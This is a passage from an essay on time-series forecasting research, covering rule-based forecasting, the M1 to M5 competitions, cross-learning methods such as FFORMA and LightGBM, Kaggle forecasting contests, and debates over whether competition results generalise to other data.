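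Armstrong suggested rule-based forecasting, a system he had developed with Fred Collopy, as the base for extrapolation. For *Rule-Based Forecasting* (1992), Collopy and Armstrong began by asking experts what they do, and found little agreement. Of 49 academics and practitioners, 32% agreed that simpler models forecast highly random series better than sophisticated ones, 24% disagreed and 44% had no opinion. Collopy and Armstrong then recorded five experts describing their reasoning aloud while forecasting six series. The five were Armstrong himself, Robert Fildes, Steven Schnaars, and Makridakis and Chatfield, who had opposed each other in 1979.

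They used these recordings and the research literature to write 99 rules that combine four simple methods: the naive forecast, a straight line fitted to the whole history, and Holt's and Brown's versions of exponential smoothing with a trend. A forecast takes five steps.

1. The analyst describes the series by 18 features. A program calculates some of them, such as whether the trend is statistically significant. The analyst judges others from a graph, such as a sudden jump in level, and supplies the causal forces from domain knowledge.
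2. The program cleans the data. If the last observation looks unusual, for example, it replaces it with the average of that observation and the forecast for the same year.
3. It estimates the current level and the trend twice, once for a short-range and once for a long-range forecast, by weighting the four methods. For the short-range level, the weights start at 20% for the naive forecast, zero for the straight line and 40% for each smoothing method. If the recent trend is unstable, the naive forecast gains 30 points and counts for half.
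4. It damps the long-range trend. A damping factor of 5% multiplies the trend by 0.95 for the second year ahead and by 0.95², or about 0.90, for the third.
5. It blends the two forecasts, giving the long-range one more weight as the horizon lengthens.

Collopy and Armstrong's forecast of General Motors' sales is an example of what judgement adds. The published history ended in 1970 with a sharp drop. They concluded from the graph that something unusual had happened, and then learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of that year's sales. Applying the rule for unusual last observations changed the forecast substantially, whereas an automatic method would have treated the drop as ordinary data.

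They developed the rules on 36 annual series from the M competition, then tested the system on 90 others in batches of 18, 36 and 36, revising the rules after each of the first two batches. Across the 90 test series, the system's median percentage error was 13% lower than that of an equally weighted combination for forecasts one year ahead, and 42% lower for six years ahead.

They had also predicted that the rules would help most for series with a clear trend, low uncertainty, a stable history and known causal forces, and nine of their ten predictions matched the results. The rules' typical error was 23% lower than that of equal weights when the causal forces were known, and about the same when they were unknown. Armstrong wanted results like this because a forecaster can check which group a new series belongs to. Armstrong and colleagues later estimated the gain at one-third under ideal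 conditions, and found that the rules neither helped nor hurt when those conditions were absent.

The test of the conditions was weaker than the test of accuracy, however. Collopy and Armstrong ran it on all 126 series, including the 90 they had used to develop the rules. They had also coded the features themselves. When they independently judged a sample of 36 series, they agreed on the causal forces for only 81% of them, and on whether growth was additive or multiplicative for 75%.

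Running the system with and without the causal forces is a cleaner test of domain knowledge. Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000) did this on 104 annual series in *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*. Using the causal forces reduced the median error by 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead. The 23% difference is much larger, perhaps partly because series with known causal forces are easier to forecast in other ways.

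The same team entered the system in M3, where several series had no more description than "Sales". They therefore treated all causal forces as unknown, and found that damping yearly trends by 40% instead of 5% then worked best. Coding the features was also slow. Two experts needed about five minutes per series, and M3 would have taken them more than 200 hours, so the team automated the coding of six of the ten features that needed judgement. Dropping Brown's method reduced the rules from 99 to 64, but raised the mean percentage error on the last 36 test series from 15.4% to 16.4%.

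### A simpler rival and eight controlled runs

Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, tested whether forecasters needed the rules by running damped-trend smoothing alone on the same series. Its median error one year ahead, averaged over the three test sets, was 2.8%, against 3.0% for the rules. Six years ahead, it was 14.8%, against 11.9% for the rules. Gardner concluded that it was difficult to call the rules consistently more accurate than a much simpler method.

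That is fair for short horizons. At six years the rules did better in two of the three test sets, but much of their lead over equal weights comes from damping. If the rules' error of 11.9% is 42% below that of equal weights, the error of equal weights was about 20.5%, so the damped trend alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference.

Gardner's paper also shows what Armstrong's cheap alternative looks like in practice. At the request of referees, he varied three procedures on the common base of damped-trend smoothing. He chose the smoothing weights to minimise either squared or absolute errors in the history, adjusted extreme observations or left them alone, and cut off irrelevant early data or kept it. These are the median percentage errors over all six years for the 126 series:

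| Treatment of the data | Squared errors | Absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Extreme observations adjusted | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Early data cut | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Both | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Minimising absolute errors helped in every row. Gardner had planned to adjust extreme observations before he saw the results, but doing so raised the median error in all four comparisons. Cutting early data helped only when he minimised absolute errors, so a researcher who had tested it with squared errors would have thought it useless. Changing one procedure at a time can miss this kind of interaction. The differences are small and come from one set of annual series, but a forecaster can act on them more easily than on a ranking of whole methods.

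The drawback is that a single researcher chooses the base, the variations and the error measure, and also runs both sides of the comparison. Competitions were meant to remove this freedom, and Armstrong praised them for doing so. Collopy and Armstrong admitted that they might have learned rules that suit only the M series, because so many people had studied that data. Entering the modified base in a competition, as Adya and colleagues did with M3, restores independent scoring.

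### The six hypotheses of 1983

Armstrong and Lusk had offered examples of the hypotheses they wanted forecasters to test. Four concern short-range forecasts, which they defined as covering periods with small changes:

1. Complexity beyond an average, a trend and seasonal factors brings no significant gain in accuracy.
2. Smoothing weights that adapt to recent errors bring no significant gain either.
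3. Where the data probably contain large measurement errors, shrinking the seasonal factors improves accuracy.
4. Combining a few different approaches brings small gains.

The other two concern long-range forecasts, which cover periods with large changes:

5. The longer the horizon, the more history the forecaster should use.
6. The longer the horizon, the more the forecaster should damp the trend.

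The case for damping trends is strong. It includes FORSYS, Gardner's results, and Collopy and Armstrong's finding that on 22 series without a statistically significant trend, Holt's undamped method had an error 50% larger than the naive forecast's. The evidence against adaptive weights is also consistent. They had no advantage in Gardner's simulations, and fixed weights were more accurate in all 14 of his comparisons of one-step forecasts on the M competition's sample of 111 series.

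Combining forecasts did better than Armstrong and Lusk expected, but only at short range. Robert Winkler reported that the simple average in the M competition beat each individual method on 53% to 70% of the series. On Collopy and Armstrong's annual data, an equally weighted combination had a median error 22% below that of a typical smoothing method one year ahead, but no advantage six years ahead. They suggested that the errors of different methods are more likely to cancel out at short range.

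The hypothesis about complexity held for a long time. Gardner's comparison fits it, since the 99 rules did not improve accuracy one year ahead. But Makridakis and colleagues report that M4 and M5 reversed the finding that simple methods are at least as accurate as sophisticated ones, and they cite cross-learning as an example of what had changed. In 1983 a complicated method usually had only one short series to learn from, so extra complexity could add little.

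There is less evidence on the seasonal factors, and two experts drew opposite conclusions from the M competition results. In theory, a random jump one December can distort the December factor for years, because Holt's seasonal method updates that factor only once a year. Gardner looked for this effect, found no sign of it, and thought the method slightly better than removing seasonality from the data first. Makridakis concluded that removing it first was more accurate. Neither comparison tests whether shrinking the factors helps.

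None of these studies isolated the effect of using more history at longer horizons. The rule-based system applies this idea, but it also changes many other things. Gardner's gain from cutting early data suggests that more history does not always help, because old observations can mislead when they come from a different process.

### Predictions made before the results

Hyndman and Fildes commented on M3 in the same journal issue as Armstrong. Both asked for future contests to study when methods work well instead of looking for winners, and Hyndman titled his comment "It's time to move from 'what' to 'why'". Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, still described himself as a "competition sceptic" after M4. He praised M4's open code and prediction intervals, but thought contests take so much work to run that they often lack clear research questions.

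Makridakis and his co-organisers took up one of Armstrong's demands by recording their predictions in advance for both M4 and M5, so that they could not invent an explanation afterwards and present it as one they had tested. They describe the outcome for M4 as positive.

How well the predictions did depends on how one classifies the methods. The M4 organisers predicted that machine-learning methods would generally be no more accurate than statistical ones, and they listed this among their findings. Fildes agreed that off-the-shelf machine learning does not automatically improve forecasts, but he pointed out that the most accurate entry, by Slawek Smyl, was a machine-learning method. Smyl's method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, so the organisers could count it as a hybrid and keep their prediction. The M5 results were further evidence for complex methods.

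Even a clearly successful prediction of this kind falls short of what Armstrong wanted, because it concerns a class of methods over a whole collection, and he wanted researchers to say for which series a method would win. Fildes made the same complaint about M4's conclusions. Practitioners can use the results to draw up a shortlist of methods, he wrote, but they cannot tell from a series' statistics whether to use a combination, Smyl's method or something simpler.

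### FFORMA

One M4 entry did use the features of each series. FFORMA, by Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and Thiyanga Talagala, came second. The name stands for feature-based forecast model averaging. It runs a pool of standard methods on a series and combines their forecasts, with weights that depend on the features of the series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality:

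$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m} w_m(x)\,\hat{y}^{(m)}, \qquad w_m(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m(x) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\hat{y}^{(m)}$ is the forecast of method $m$, and $w_m(x)$ is its weight. FFORMA in effect selects a single method when one weight is close to 1, and averages the pool when the weights are similar. A machine-learning program learns the weights from the whole collection of series by finding which ones would have given the best forecasts of the last part of each published history.

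FFORMA is similar to rule-based forecasting, which also uses features to set weights. Collopy and Armstrong wrote their rules by hand and gave a reason for each, whereas FFORMA's weights are learned and come without reasons. Learning them takes a large collection of series, which Armstrong had asked for in 2001 and M4 supplied.

FFORMA's second place does not show how much the features contributed, because the method also benefits from combining forecasts. Measuring their contribution requires comparing FFORMA with an equal-weights average of the same pool of methods. This is Armstrong's test, in which one procedure changes and the rest stays the same. Fildes reports that he and Fotios Petropoulos had earlier found that features of the monthly M3 series could indicate when choosing one method would beat combining. The differences in accuracy were small, but he expected larger ones on data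 where the methods' accuracy varies more.

### What organisers have taken up

In their 2021 survey, Makridakis and colleagues compared seventeen contests on ten design attributes: scope, diversity of the data, data structure, granularity, amount of data, horizon, evaluation setup, performance measures, benchmarks and learning. Seven of the contests ran on Kaggle, five were M competitions, three concerned energy, and the other two were the tourism contest and Crone's neural-network contest.

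The seventeen contests did almost nothing to meet Armstrong's request for criteria beyond accuracy. None asked entrants for decisions or scored forecasts by their cost or usefulness. The energy contest GEFCom 2014 came closest, since its organisers adjusted the accuracy scores for simplicity and quality. M6, which began the year after the survey, partly met the request by asking entrants for investment decisions.

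Organisers have done more to let entrants use domain knowledge. Eleven of the seventeen contests supplied explanatory variables, such as weather or promotions. Supplying such information is harder with large mixed collections, because entrants can also use it to cheat. Makridakis and colleagues advise against publishing dates in contests like M4, since entrants might use them to find the actual values. But without a name and a date, nobody could have recognised the strike in General Motors' sales. Live contests avoid this conflict, and in M6 participants could use anything they knew about the shares.

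None of the ten attributes concerns testing forecasting procedures one at a time, and organisers have mostly left such tests to researchers who work with the published code afterwards. Contests run by companies on Kaggle are the least helpful for this purpose. Makridakis and colleagues found that they put little emphasis on learning and compared entries with very weak benchmarks. Most used a forecast of zero for everything as the benchmark, and a contest on bakery deliveries used a forecast of seven.

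The survey recommends more diverse data and competitions on artificial series as ways to learn which conditions suit each method. Organisers who generate the series can vary the trend, noise or sudden breaks and see which methods still forecast well. This would provide the controlled conditions Armstrong wanted, but researchers would still have to check that the same features predict the best method in real data.

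## What the M competitions found, and whether they sped up progress

If shared data and common scoring speed up progress, the best new methods should beat simple ones by a wider margin in each successive contest. For twenty years this did not happen in the M competitions, where simple methods forecast about as well as complicated ones. Only M4 and M5 reversed that result.

### Four findings, repeated

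In the 1979 study, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast beat Box–Jenkins by 1.4% on MAPE and simple exponential smoothing beat it by 2.61%, according to Makridakis and Petropoulos. They probably mean percentage points, since their figures for M3 are in points. The University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists four conclusions from the 1982 contest:

1. Complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
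2. The ranking of methods changes with the error measure.
3. A combination is, on average, more accurate than the methods that go into it.
4. The accuracy of a method depends on the horizon.

The differences behind the first conclusion were small. Over all the data, Makridakis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average ranks of the leading methods and that of seasonally adjusted simple smoothing. But on the 181 yearly series, Holt's method, its seasonal version, Carbone's AEP and Bayesian forecasting each ranked about one place better, out of 21, than simple smoothing, which cannot project a trend. On the 617 monthly series, simple smoothing ranked slightly better than all four. The organisers also found that errors varied far more between series than between methods.

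M3 led its organisers to similar conclusions, according to University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. The most accurate entry, Theta, had an average sMAPE of 13.0%, which was 1 percentage point (7%) below Box–Jenkins, 1.31 points (9%) below simple smoothing and 2.46 points (16%) below the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Hyndman doubts that M3 supported the first of these conclusions, because neither of its two best entries was obviously simple at the time. ForecastPro chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series, and Theta's simplicity only became clear later.

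M3 had only one neural-network entry, AutomatANN, which did relatively poorly. Sven Crone's 2006 contest, NN3, tested neural networks again on M3 data. In *Advances in forecasting with neural networks?*, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011) report that several neural networks beat AutomatANN, but only one beat damped smoothing, a method that a firm could run in seconds, on sMAPE. A complicated new statistical method beat every benchmark, so Hyndman's statement that no entry outperformed the original M3 contestants is too strong. In 2018, Makridakis and two co-workers compared statistical and machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, and the statistical methods were again more accurate.

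### Why simple methods did well for so long

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry were not surprised by M3. In *Explaining the results of the M3 forecasting competition* (2001), they argued that the four findings would be false only if the process behind each series stayed the same over time. In that case, a model that described the past well would forecast best at every horizon, models that included causes would beat those that did not, and averaging forecasts would bring no gain. Priestley had taken essentially this position in 1974.

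Clements and Hendry concluded that the assumption of constancy is wrong. Economies go through legal, political, financial and technological changes, and a model fitted to the past keeps forecasting a return to conditions that have ended. Shifts in the average level harm forecasts most. Poorly specified models and inefficient estimates also make forecasts worse, but Clements and Hendry consider them secondary.

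When the level of a series shifts, a model that was correct before the shift can become less accurate than the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Suppose monthly sales vary around a steady level with random noise of variance 1. A forecaster who knows the level and forecasts it every month has an expected squared error of 1, the best possible. The naive forecast has an expected squared error of 2, because its error includes both last month's noise and this month's. If the level then jumps by 3, continuing to forecast the old level gives an expected squared error of $1 + 3^2 = 10$, while the naive forecast's expected squared error returns to 2 as soon as it has one observation at the new level.

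| Forecast | No shift | After a shift | One forecast in five after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Naive | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two | 1.25 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The model comes last even though it is exactly right four times out of five. The average comes first, although it is not the best forecast in either situation. The M competitions found the same about combinations. If the level had jumped by less than about 2.2, forecasting the old level would have beaten the naive forecast overall.

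Clements and Hendry had made a similar argument about causal models in *On winning forecasting competitions in economics* (1999). A model that includes the right causes can lose to a simpler one that ignores them, if the simpler model adapts faster after a structural break. This could explain the M competition's results, but so could short series, because a complicated model is estimated badly from a short series even if the structure never changes. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* reports that many of the series in the sample of 111 had obviously changed structure, while many others were very short or had histories that contained little information about the future. The contest results alone cannot separate the effects of structural change from those of short series.

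### M4 and M5

The winner of M4, Slawek Smyl of Uber, had an sMAPE 9.4% below that of Comb, the main benchmark. Sixteen entries beat Comb, by an average of 4.49%, and the top six beat it by more than 5%. Complexity alone did not help, though. The software company SAS reported that all six entries using only machine learning finished behind Comb. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The sixth-placed entry, by Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov, was simply the median of four statistical forecasts.

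Makridakis and Petropoulos nevertheless described M4 as a "forecasting spring" after a long winter. They contrasted the loss of Box–Jenkins in 1979 with Smyl's 19.3% improvement over the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The 19.3% is the difference between the two errors as a percentage of Smyl's error. His sMAPE was 11.4% and the naive forecast's was 13.6%, so he reduced the naive forecast's error by 16%, as much as Theta had in M3.

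Forecasting methods did improve over those eighteen years. The organisers also ran Theta on the M4 data, where it beat the naive forecast by only 9%. The naive forecast was harder to beat on the M4 series, so Smyl's 16% was a real advance. Margins from different contests therefore cannot be compared directly to measure progress. A researcher has to run the old method on the new data, or the new method on the old.

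In M5 the lead was larger. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, YeonJun Im, a South Korean undergraduate, had an error 22.4% lower than the benchmark. The benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. He trained 220 models on different groups of products, such as those in one store or one department, and forecast each series with the plain average of six. Half of the models used their own forecasts as inputs when forecasting later days. These were more accurate on average but less stable, so he combined them with models that did not.

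Of the 5,507 teams in the M5 competition, 48.4% beat the naive forecast, 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast, and only 415, or 7.5%, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark.

The winners' advantage also varied with the level of detail. The organisers scored forecasts at twelve levels, from the company's total sales down to one product in one store, and gave each level equal weight. For total sales, the top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40% on average. At the three most detailed levels, where a product may sell nothing for days, the improvement was about 3%. Those levels contain most of the 42,840 series and are the ones a shop uses to restock its shelves.

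### What had changed since M3

Cross-learning, which trains one model on many series, overcame the problem of short histories. A yearly M4 series can have as few as 13 observations, too few to estimate a neural network, but the 23,000 yearly series together have at least 299,000. After NN3, whose longest series had 126 observations, Hyndman wrote that neural networks suit time series poorly because the series are short. He was right about networks trained on one series at a time. Smyl trained his on many, and used exponential smoothing to track the level and seasons of each series separately. This also fits Clements and Hendry's account, since smoothing adapts quickly when the level shifts.

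More series do not help automatically. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* includes results for a pooled regression, a simple cross-learning method that fits one linear equation to a whole dataset. Its sMAPE can be compared with that of the best baseline fitted to each series separately:

| Data | Best single-series baseline | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| M3 monthly | 13.86 (Theta) | 15.17 |
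| M4 monthly | 13.01 (Theta) | 13.74 |
| M4 yearly | 14.56 (Theta) | 14.53 |
| M4 weekly | 7.30 (TBATS) | 7.43 |
| M4 hourly | 28.12 (TBATS) | 11.68 |

TBATS is a form of exponential smoothing that handles several seasonal cycles. The pooled regression lost on the 48,000 monthly series but won by a wide margin on the 414 hourly ones. Hourly series are long and many follow a similar daily pattern, so one equation can fit them all. The monthly series are a mixture of unrelated economic data. A simple cross-learning method therefore needs series that resemble each other, and Smyl's success on the mixed M4 data required a more flexible method.

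In the archive's results, ARIMA had a lower sMAPE than automatic exponential smoothing on the monthly M4 series (13.08% against 13.53%) and the lowest error of all the baselines on the daily series. These results also give reason to doubt a conclusion that forecasters such as Michael Gilliland of SAS drew from M4, that it was time to abandon ARIMA.

M5 suited cross-learning much better, because its series covered the same days and came from the same company. The organisers credit cross-learning with much of the gain. They also note that essentially all of the top 50 teams used it, so the ranking cannot show how much it contributed. The teams that did not use it mostly ranked lower and differed in many other ways. M5 also supplied data on prices, promotions and special events, which all the winners used. Adding this information to the benchmarks reduced the error of exponential smoothing by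 about 6% and that of ARIMA by 13%. The lead of 22.4% therefore combines the effects of cross-learning, a different algorithm and more information.

Computing power also mattered. When the M4 organisers ran the methods on standard hardware, the naive forecast took 12 seconds for all 100,000 series, and the two best entries took 6 and 32 days. Makridakis and Petropoulos doubted that anyone could have run such a contest ten years earlier. They considered the arrival of full-time forecasting specialists the most important cause of the improvement, followed by advances in machine learning and then faster computers. None of these three began with the M competitions, so even the organisers mostly attributed the improvement to developments elsewhere that M4 revealed.

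### Influence on research

The early contests had little effect on theory. In *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, Fildes and Makridakis (1995) examined citations and found little work by theoretical statisticians that took up the results. They concluded that the field had made little or no progress in revising its dominant assumptions. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes examined more recent citations and found that researchers outside forecasting still neglected the contests.

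Clements and Hendry objected to the similar complaint in the M3 report, since they had published two books and more than a dozen papers analysing the four findings. Both sides may be right, because the work of two econometricians doesn't show that the whole discipline responded. But Clements and Hendry also said that the gap between theory and the contest results, together with the repeated failures of macroeconomic forecasts, had prompted their research. This is direct testimony that the competitions influenced theory, though slowly. Hendry later entered M4 with Castle and Doornik, applying the same ideas about changing data, and their method, Card, finished ninth. *Forecasting principles from experience with forecasting competitions* describes how they then used what they learned about the data to improve Card.

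Researchers who develop forecasting methods responded sooner. Hyndman credits the 1982 paper with turning their attention from the mathematical properties of models to accuracy, and with making them think about automation and overfitting (fitting a model so closely to past data that it also learns the noise). Hyndman, who edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* for many years, wrote that a new method was difficult to publish there unless it could compete with the original M3 entries. This requirement stops authors from choosing data that suit their method. It also favours methods that do well on short business series, which may have made methods that need more data harder to publish in the journal.

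The influence on business is harder to see. Gilliland called the state of forecasting in firms a "shocking disappointment", a remark Makridakis and Petropoulos quoted in their article celebrating M4.

### Whether the contests caused the progress

The clearest case of a contest leading to a better method is N-BEATS, a neural network that Boris Oreshkin and colleagues developed using M4's open data and published a year after the contest. It builds a forecast in stages, each working on the part of the history that earlier stages have not explained, and it contains no exponential smoothing or other statistical method. *N-BEATS* (2019) reports tests on the M3, M4 and tourism data, with an error about 3% lower than Smyl's on M4. A year later the runner-up in M5, Matthias Anderer, used N-BEATS to forecast the upper levels of Walmart's sales and adjusted his LightGBM forecasts to match.

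The M5 winner used LightGBM, a general-purpose program that had already won Kaggle contests on grocery sales and restaurant visits. M5 confirmed its strength on a larger scale and compared it with statistical benchmarks, which the Kaggle contests lacked. Earlier competitions had helped to establish LightGBM as a forecasting tool, but its development did not depend on them.

Competitions probably did more to spread LightGBM than to improve it. During M5, participants published about 650 notebooks of code on Kaggle, most using variants of the same approach, and opened about 600 discussion topics. M5 was the first Kaggle contest for 1,563 participants, including 15 of the top 100. A newcomer could copy a good method in an afternoon, which would have taken much longer with only a journal description.

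Contest data are also still used after the contests end, for example to test pretrained forecasting models. These models, such as Nixtla's TimeGPT, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, extend cross-learning to very large mixed collections of series, and then forecast a new series without further fitting. CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark results, treats M4 as the standard test for them. It rates them roughly level with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but rates simple combinations of statistical methods as still better on many single series. M4 scores are only informative if the models did not learn the published answers in training.

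Nobody can test directly whether the M competitions sped up progress, because no comparable field had the same computers and data but no shared tests. The similar results of the contests before M4 are a reason for caution about crediting them with faster progress. Those three contests, held over eighteen years, improved forecasting mainly by showing which complications were useless. That saved effort, but it may also have discouraged work on neural networks, which needed larger collections than the organisers had supplied. Once M4 supplied 100,000 series, a better neural network followed within a year. The size and kind of the data may therefore have mattered more than the contest itself.

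## Whether results carry over to other data

M4 and M5 used different data and had different winning methods, so a firm cannot assume that either contest's winner would be best for its own sales figures. Some forecasters think a firm can find out which method is best only by testing on its own data. Others think that results from a large and varied enough collection of series also hold for many series outside it.

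### The sceptics' case

Fildes writes in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* that if methods perform consistently across business and economic series, a firm can adopt whichever did best in a large contest. But each organisation has its own customers and processes, and its series may differ greatly from typical ones. In that case, Fildes argues, a firm should use contest results to draw up a shortlist and then hold its own contest to choose from it.

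His example compares M4's daily company series with daily series from a retail dataset that he had studied with Shaohui Ma:

| | M4 daily series | Retail series |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1,476 | 2,000 |
| sMAPE of exponential smoothing, short horizon | 1.665% | 11.1% |
| Its improvement on the seasonal naive forecast, one day ahead | About 15% | About 27% |
| Most accurate of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta | ARIMA | ARIMA |

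A retailer that judged by M4 would consider an error of 11.1% terrible, even though exponential smoothing helped more on the retail data than on M4. But ARIMA came first on both datasets, so a retailer choosing among these three methods would have chosen well by following M4. Fildes's evidence on machine learning is a stronger reason not to rely on M4. He and Ma found that a carefully applied machine-learning method improved on standard methods by more than 10% on retail data, whereas every M4 entry that used only machine learning did worse than the main benchmark.

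Kolassa (2008), who produced automatic forecasts for large European retail chains, argued that firms should not use published error figures as targets. He had seen normal errors at grocers range from 20% to 60% for weekly sales one week ahead, depending on factors such as promotions and the amount of fresh produce. Surveys of companies were no better guide. In one series of surveys, the average error of short-range forecasts rose from 15% in 1984 to 24% in 2006, but Kolassa presumed that different companies had answered each time.

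He gave several reasons why errors differ so much. Lawn mower sales depend on the weather in early summer, while canned soup sells steadily except during promotions, which the manufacturer schedules. Sales at one shop are harder to forecast than the combined sales of all the shops that a warehouse supplies. Shops also record sales rather than demand, so if strawberries sell out by noon, an excellent forecast of demand will look like a large overestimate.

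M2, which used real company data, showed the same variation. For forecasts one year ahead, the best method's average error was 3.8% for a paper company and 23% for a pharmaceutical company. The best method was a combination of smoothing methods for the paper company, damped smoothing for the pharmaceutical company and a car maker, and a seasonal naive forecast for Honeywell. Each company supplied only four to seven series, so chance could explain much of the difference in which method was best, but it is less likely to explain a sixfold difference in error.

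Kolassa thought the M competitions were of some use to firms, because they had given practitioners good reason to consider relatively simple methods.

### The case for generalising

The M4 organisers claimed that M3 and M4 give "a good representation of the forecasting reality in the business world." Despite his criticism of rankings, Armstrong had taken a similar position on the M competition in 1992, in a reply to commentators on his work with Collopy.

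Stephen Taylor, who studied financial forecasting, wrote that it was unwise to apply one competition's results in a different context. Patrick Thompson took up Newbold's objection that the M competition's series were not a random sample, and argued that formal inference therefore extends only to the series in the contest. Chatfield gave the example of a study by Fildes in which all the series came from a single telephone company and had a downward trend, which ruled out simple exponential smoothing at once.

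Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, argued that the M competition's results generalise. Their better argument was that they had repeated their analyses of the M competition on four other datasets and reached very similar conclusions about methods. They also argued that there would be little reason to do such research if results did not generalise, but this only explains why researchers want them to.

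They claimed only that results carry over to similar data, and suggested describing series by their features so that others could judge the similarity. Chatfield's telephone series all declined, so a forecaster would compare them with other declining series, not with the M competition as a whole. This limited claim leaves much less to disagree about, but forecasters still need to measure how similar two collections are.

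### Maps of a collection

Kang, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Visualising forecasting algorithm performance using time series instance spaces*, proposed drawing each series as a point on a map. A computer first calculates a few features of every series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. Hyndman's slides, *Exploring time series collections*, show how. A standard procedure splits the series $Y_t$ into a trend $T_t$, a seasonal pattern $S_t$ and a remainder $R_t$, and then

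$$\text{trend strength} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_t - S_t)} \qquad \text{seasonal strength} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_t - T_t)}$$

Suppose a monthly series has a variance of 5 after its trend and seasonal pattern are both removed. If removing only the seasonal pattern leaves a variance of 50, the trend strength is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. If removing only the trend leaves a variance of 20, the seasonal strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A value near 0 means that the trend or seasonal pattern is negligible compared with the remaining variation.

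A third feature, spectral entropy, measures predictability. It is low when a trend or a few regular cycles account for most of the movement in a series, and high when the series looks like noise. The other features are the length of the season, the correlation between successive values, and a measure of whether the fluctuations grow with the level of the series.

A map of six features would need six dimensions, so principal component analysis reduces the features to two weighted sums that preserve most of the differences between series. Nearby points on the map represent series with broadly similar features, and an empty region represents a kind of series that the collection lacks. Researchers can also colour each point by the method that forecast that series best.

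Kang and colleagues found M3 less diverse than they would have liked, and developed a way to generate artificial series with chosen features to fill the gaps. Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, compared M4 with older benchmark collections and concluded that many of these may deviate from reality. They took M4 as the standard for reality, so their comparison cannot show whether M4 resembles the data that firms have. Two of them, Spiliotis and Makridakis, had helped to organise M4. Fildes thought their findings were hard to reconcile with the organisers' claim, because M3 and M4 resembled each other but differed from other standard datasets in ways that might affect which methods do well.

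Makridakis and colleagues have since argued that a contest's results generalise only if its data are diverse. They also cite a proposal that organisers should define the population they draw their series from and state how far the findings apply, for example by using maps.

### Six Kaggle contests

Practitioners' main complaint about M4 was that it left out much of what firms forecast. The makers of ForecastPro said that many of its weekly series were unlike those they usually saw in business. Fry and Brundage of Google, in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), also said that M4 differed from the problems they worked on. They wanted more daily and weekly data, and information on prices, promotions and how products are grouped into departments and stores.

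Several companies had already run similar contests on Kaggle. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) reviewed six of them in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* to see which of M4's lessons held.

| Contest | Forecasts | Series | Winner's main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | Weekly sales by department | 3,331 | Statistical |
| Walmart stormy weather, 2015 | Daily product sales around storms | 255 | Statistical |
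| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily sales by store | 1,115 | Decision trees |
| Wikipedia, 2017 | Daily page views | About 145,000 | Neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita, 2018 | Daily product sales by store | About 210,000 | Decision trees and neural networks |
| Recruit, 2018 | Daily restaurant visits | 821 | Decision trees and neural networks |

Two of M4's findings held in all six contests. Every winner combined several models and used cross-learning, sometimes alongside models fitted to single series. The winners were also much more accurate than simple methods. Depending on the contest, the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts had an error 36% to 291% higher than the winner's.

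M4's results on statistical methods did not carry over as well. Combinations of mostly statistical methods had filled most of M4's top places, but machine learning clearly won the last four Kaggle contests. In the Rossmann contest, the best entry built on conventional time series models came 26th, and the winner beat it by 11%. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute this to the Kaggle series, most of which were intermittent, meaning they had periods with no sales or visits, and came with useful additional information. But the two contests that statistical methods won were also the oldest, held before forecasters had learned to adapt decision trees and neural networks to time series. Bojer and Meldgaard acknowledge that nobody knows whether statistical methods would still win them today.

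The review also found that data on promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations improved forecasts in most contests. Weather and economic variables hardly helped, although entrants received the actual values, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even in the contest about storms, the winner reported that weather data added little.

These findings are incomplete because many of the top 25 entrants in each contest never described their methods. Kaggle also did not release the test data, so Bojer and Meldgaard could not try other error measures or test whether small differences in score were significant.

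They also mapped the six Kaggle datasets against M3 and M4. About 95% of the M3 and M4 series are monthly, quarterly or yearly, and they tend to have strong trends and similar successive values. The Kaggle series tend to have higher entropy. In four of the Kaggle contests, more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree, while M4 excluded such series. M4 does contain a few series like those on Kaggle, but part of the Favorita data lies outside the region of the map that M4 covers.

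Bojer and Meldgaard then used the Kaggle results to predict the outcome of M5 before its results were known. They expected its data to resemble Favorita's, the winner to use cross-learning, and combinations to take the top places. They also expected decision trees and neural networks to beat the standard benchmarks. M5's two best entries used methods that fitted these predictions, which is good evidence that results carry over between similar datasets. However, M5 also ran on Kaggle, where participants reuse code from earlier contests, so the results may have been similar partly because of the participants rather than the data.

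### Where maps mislead

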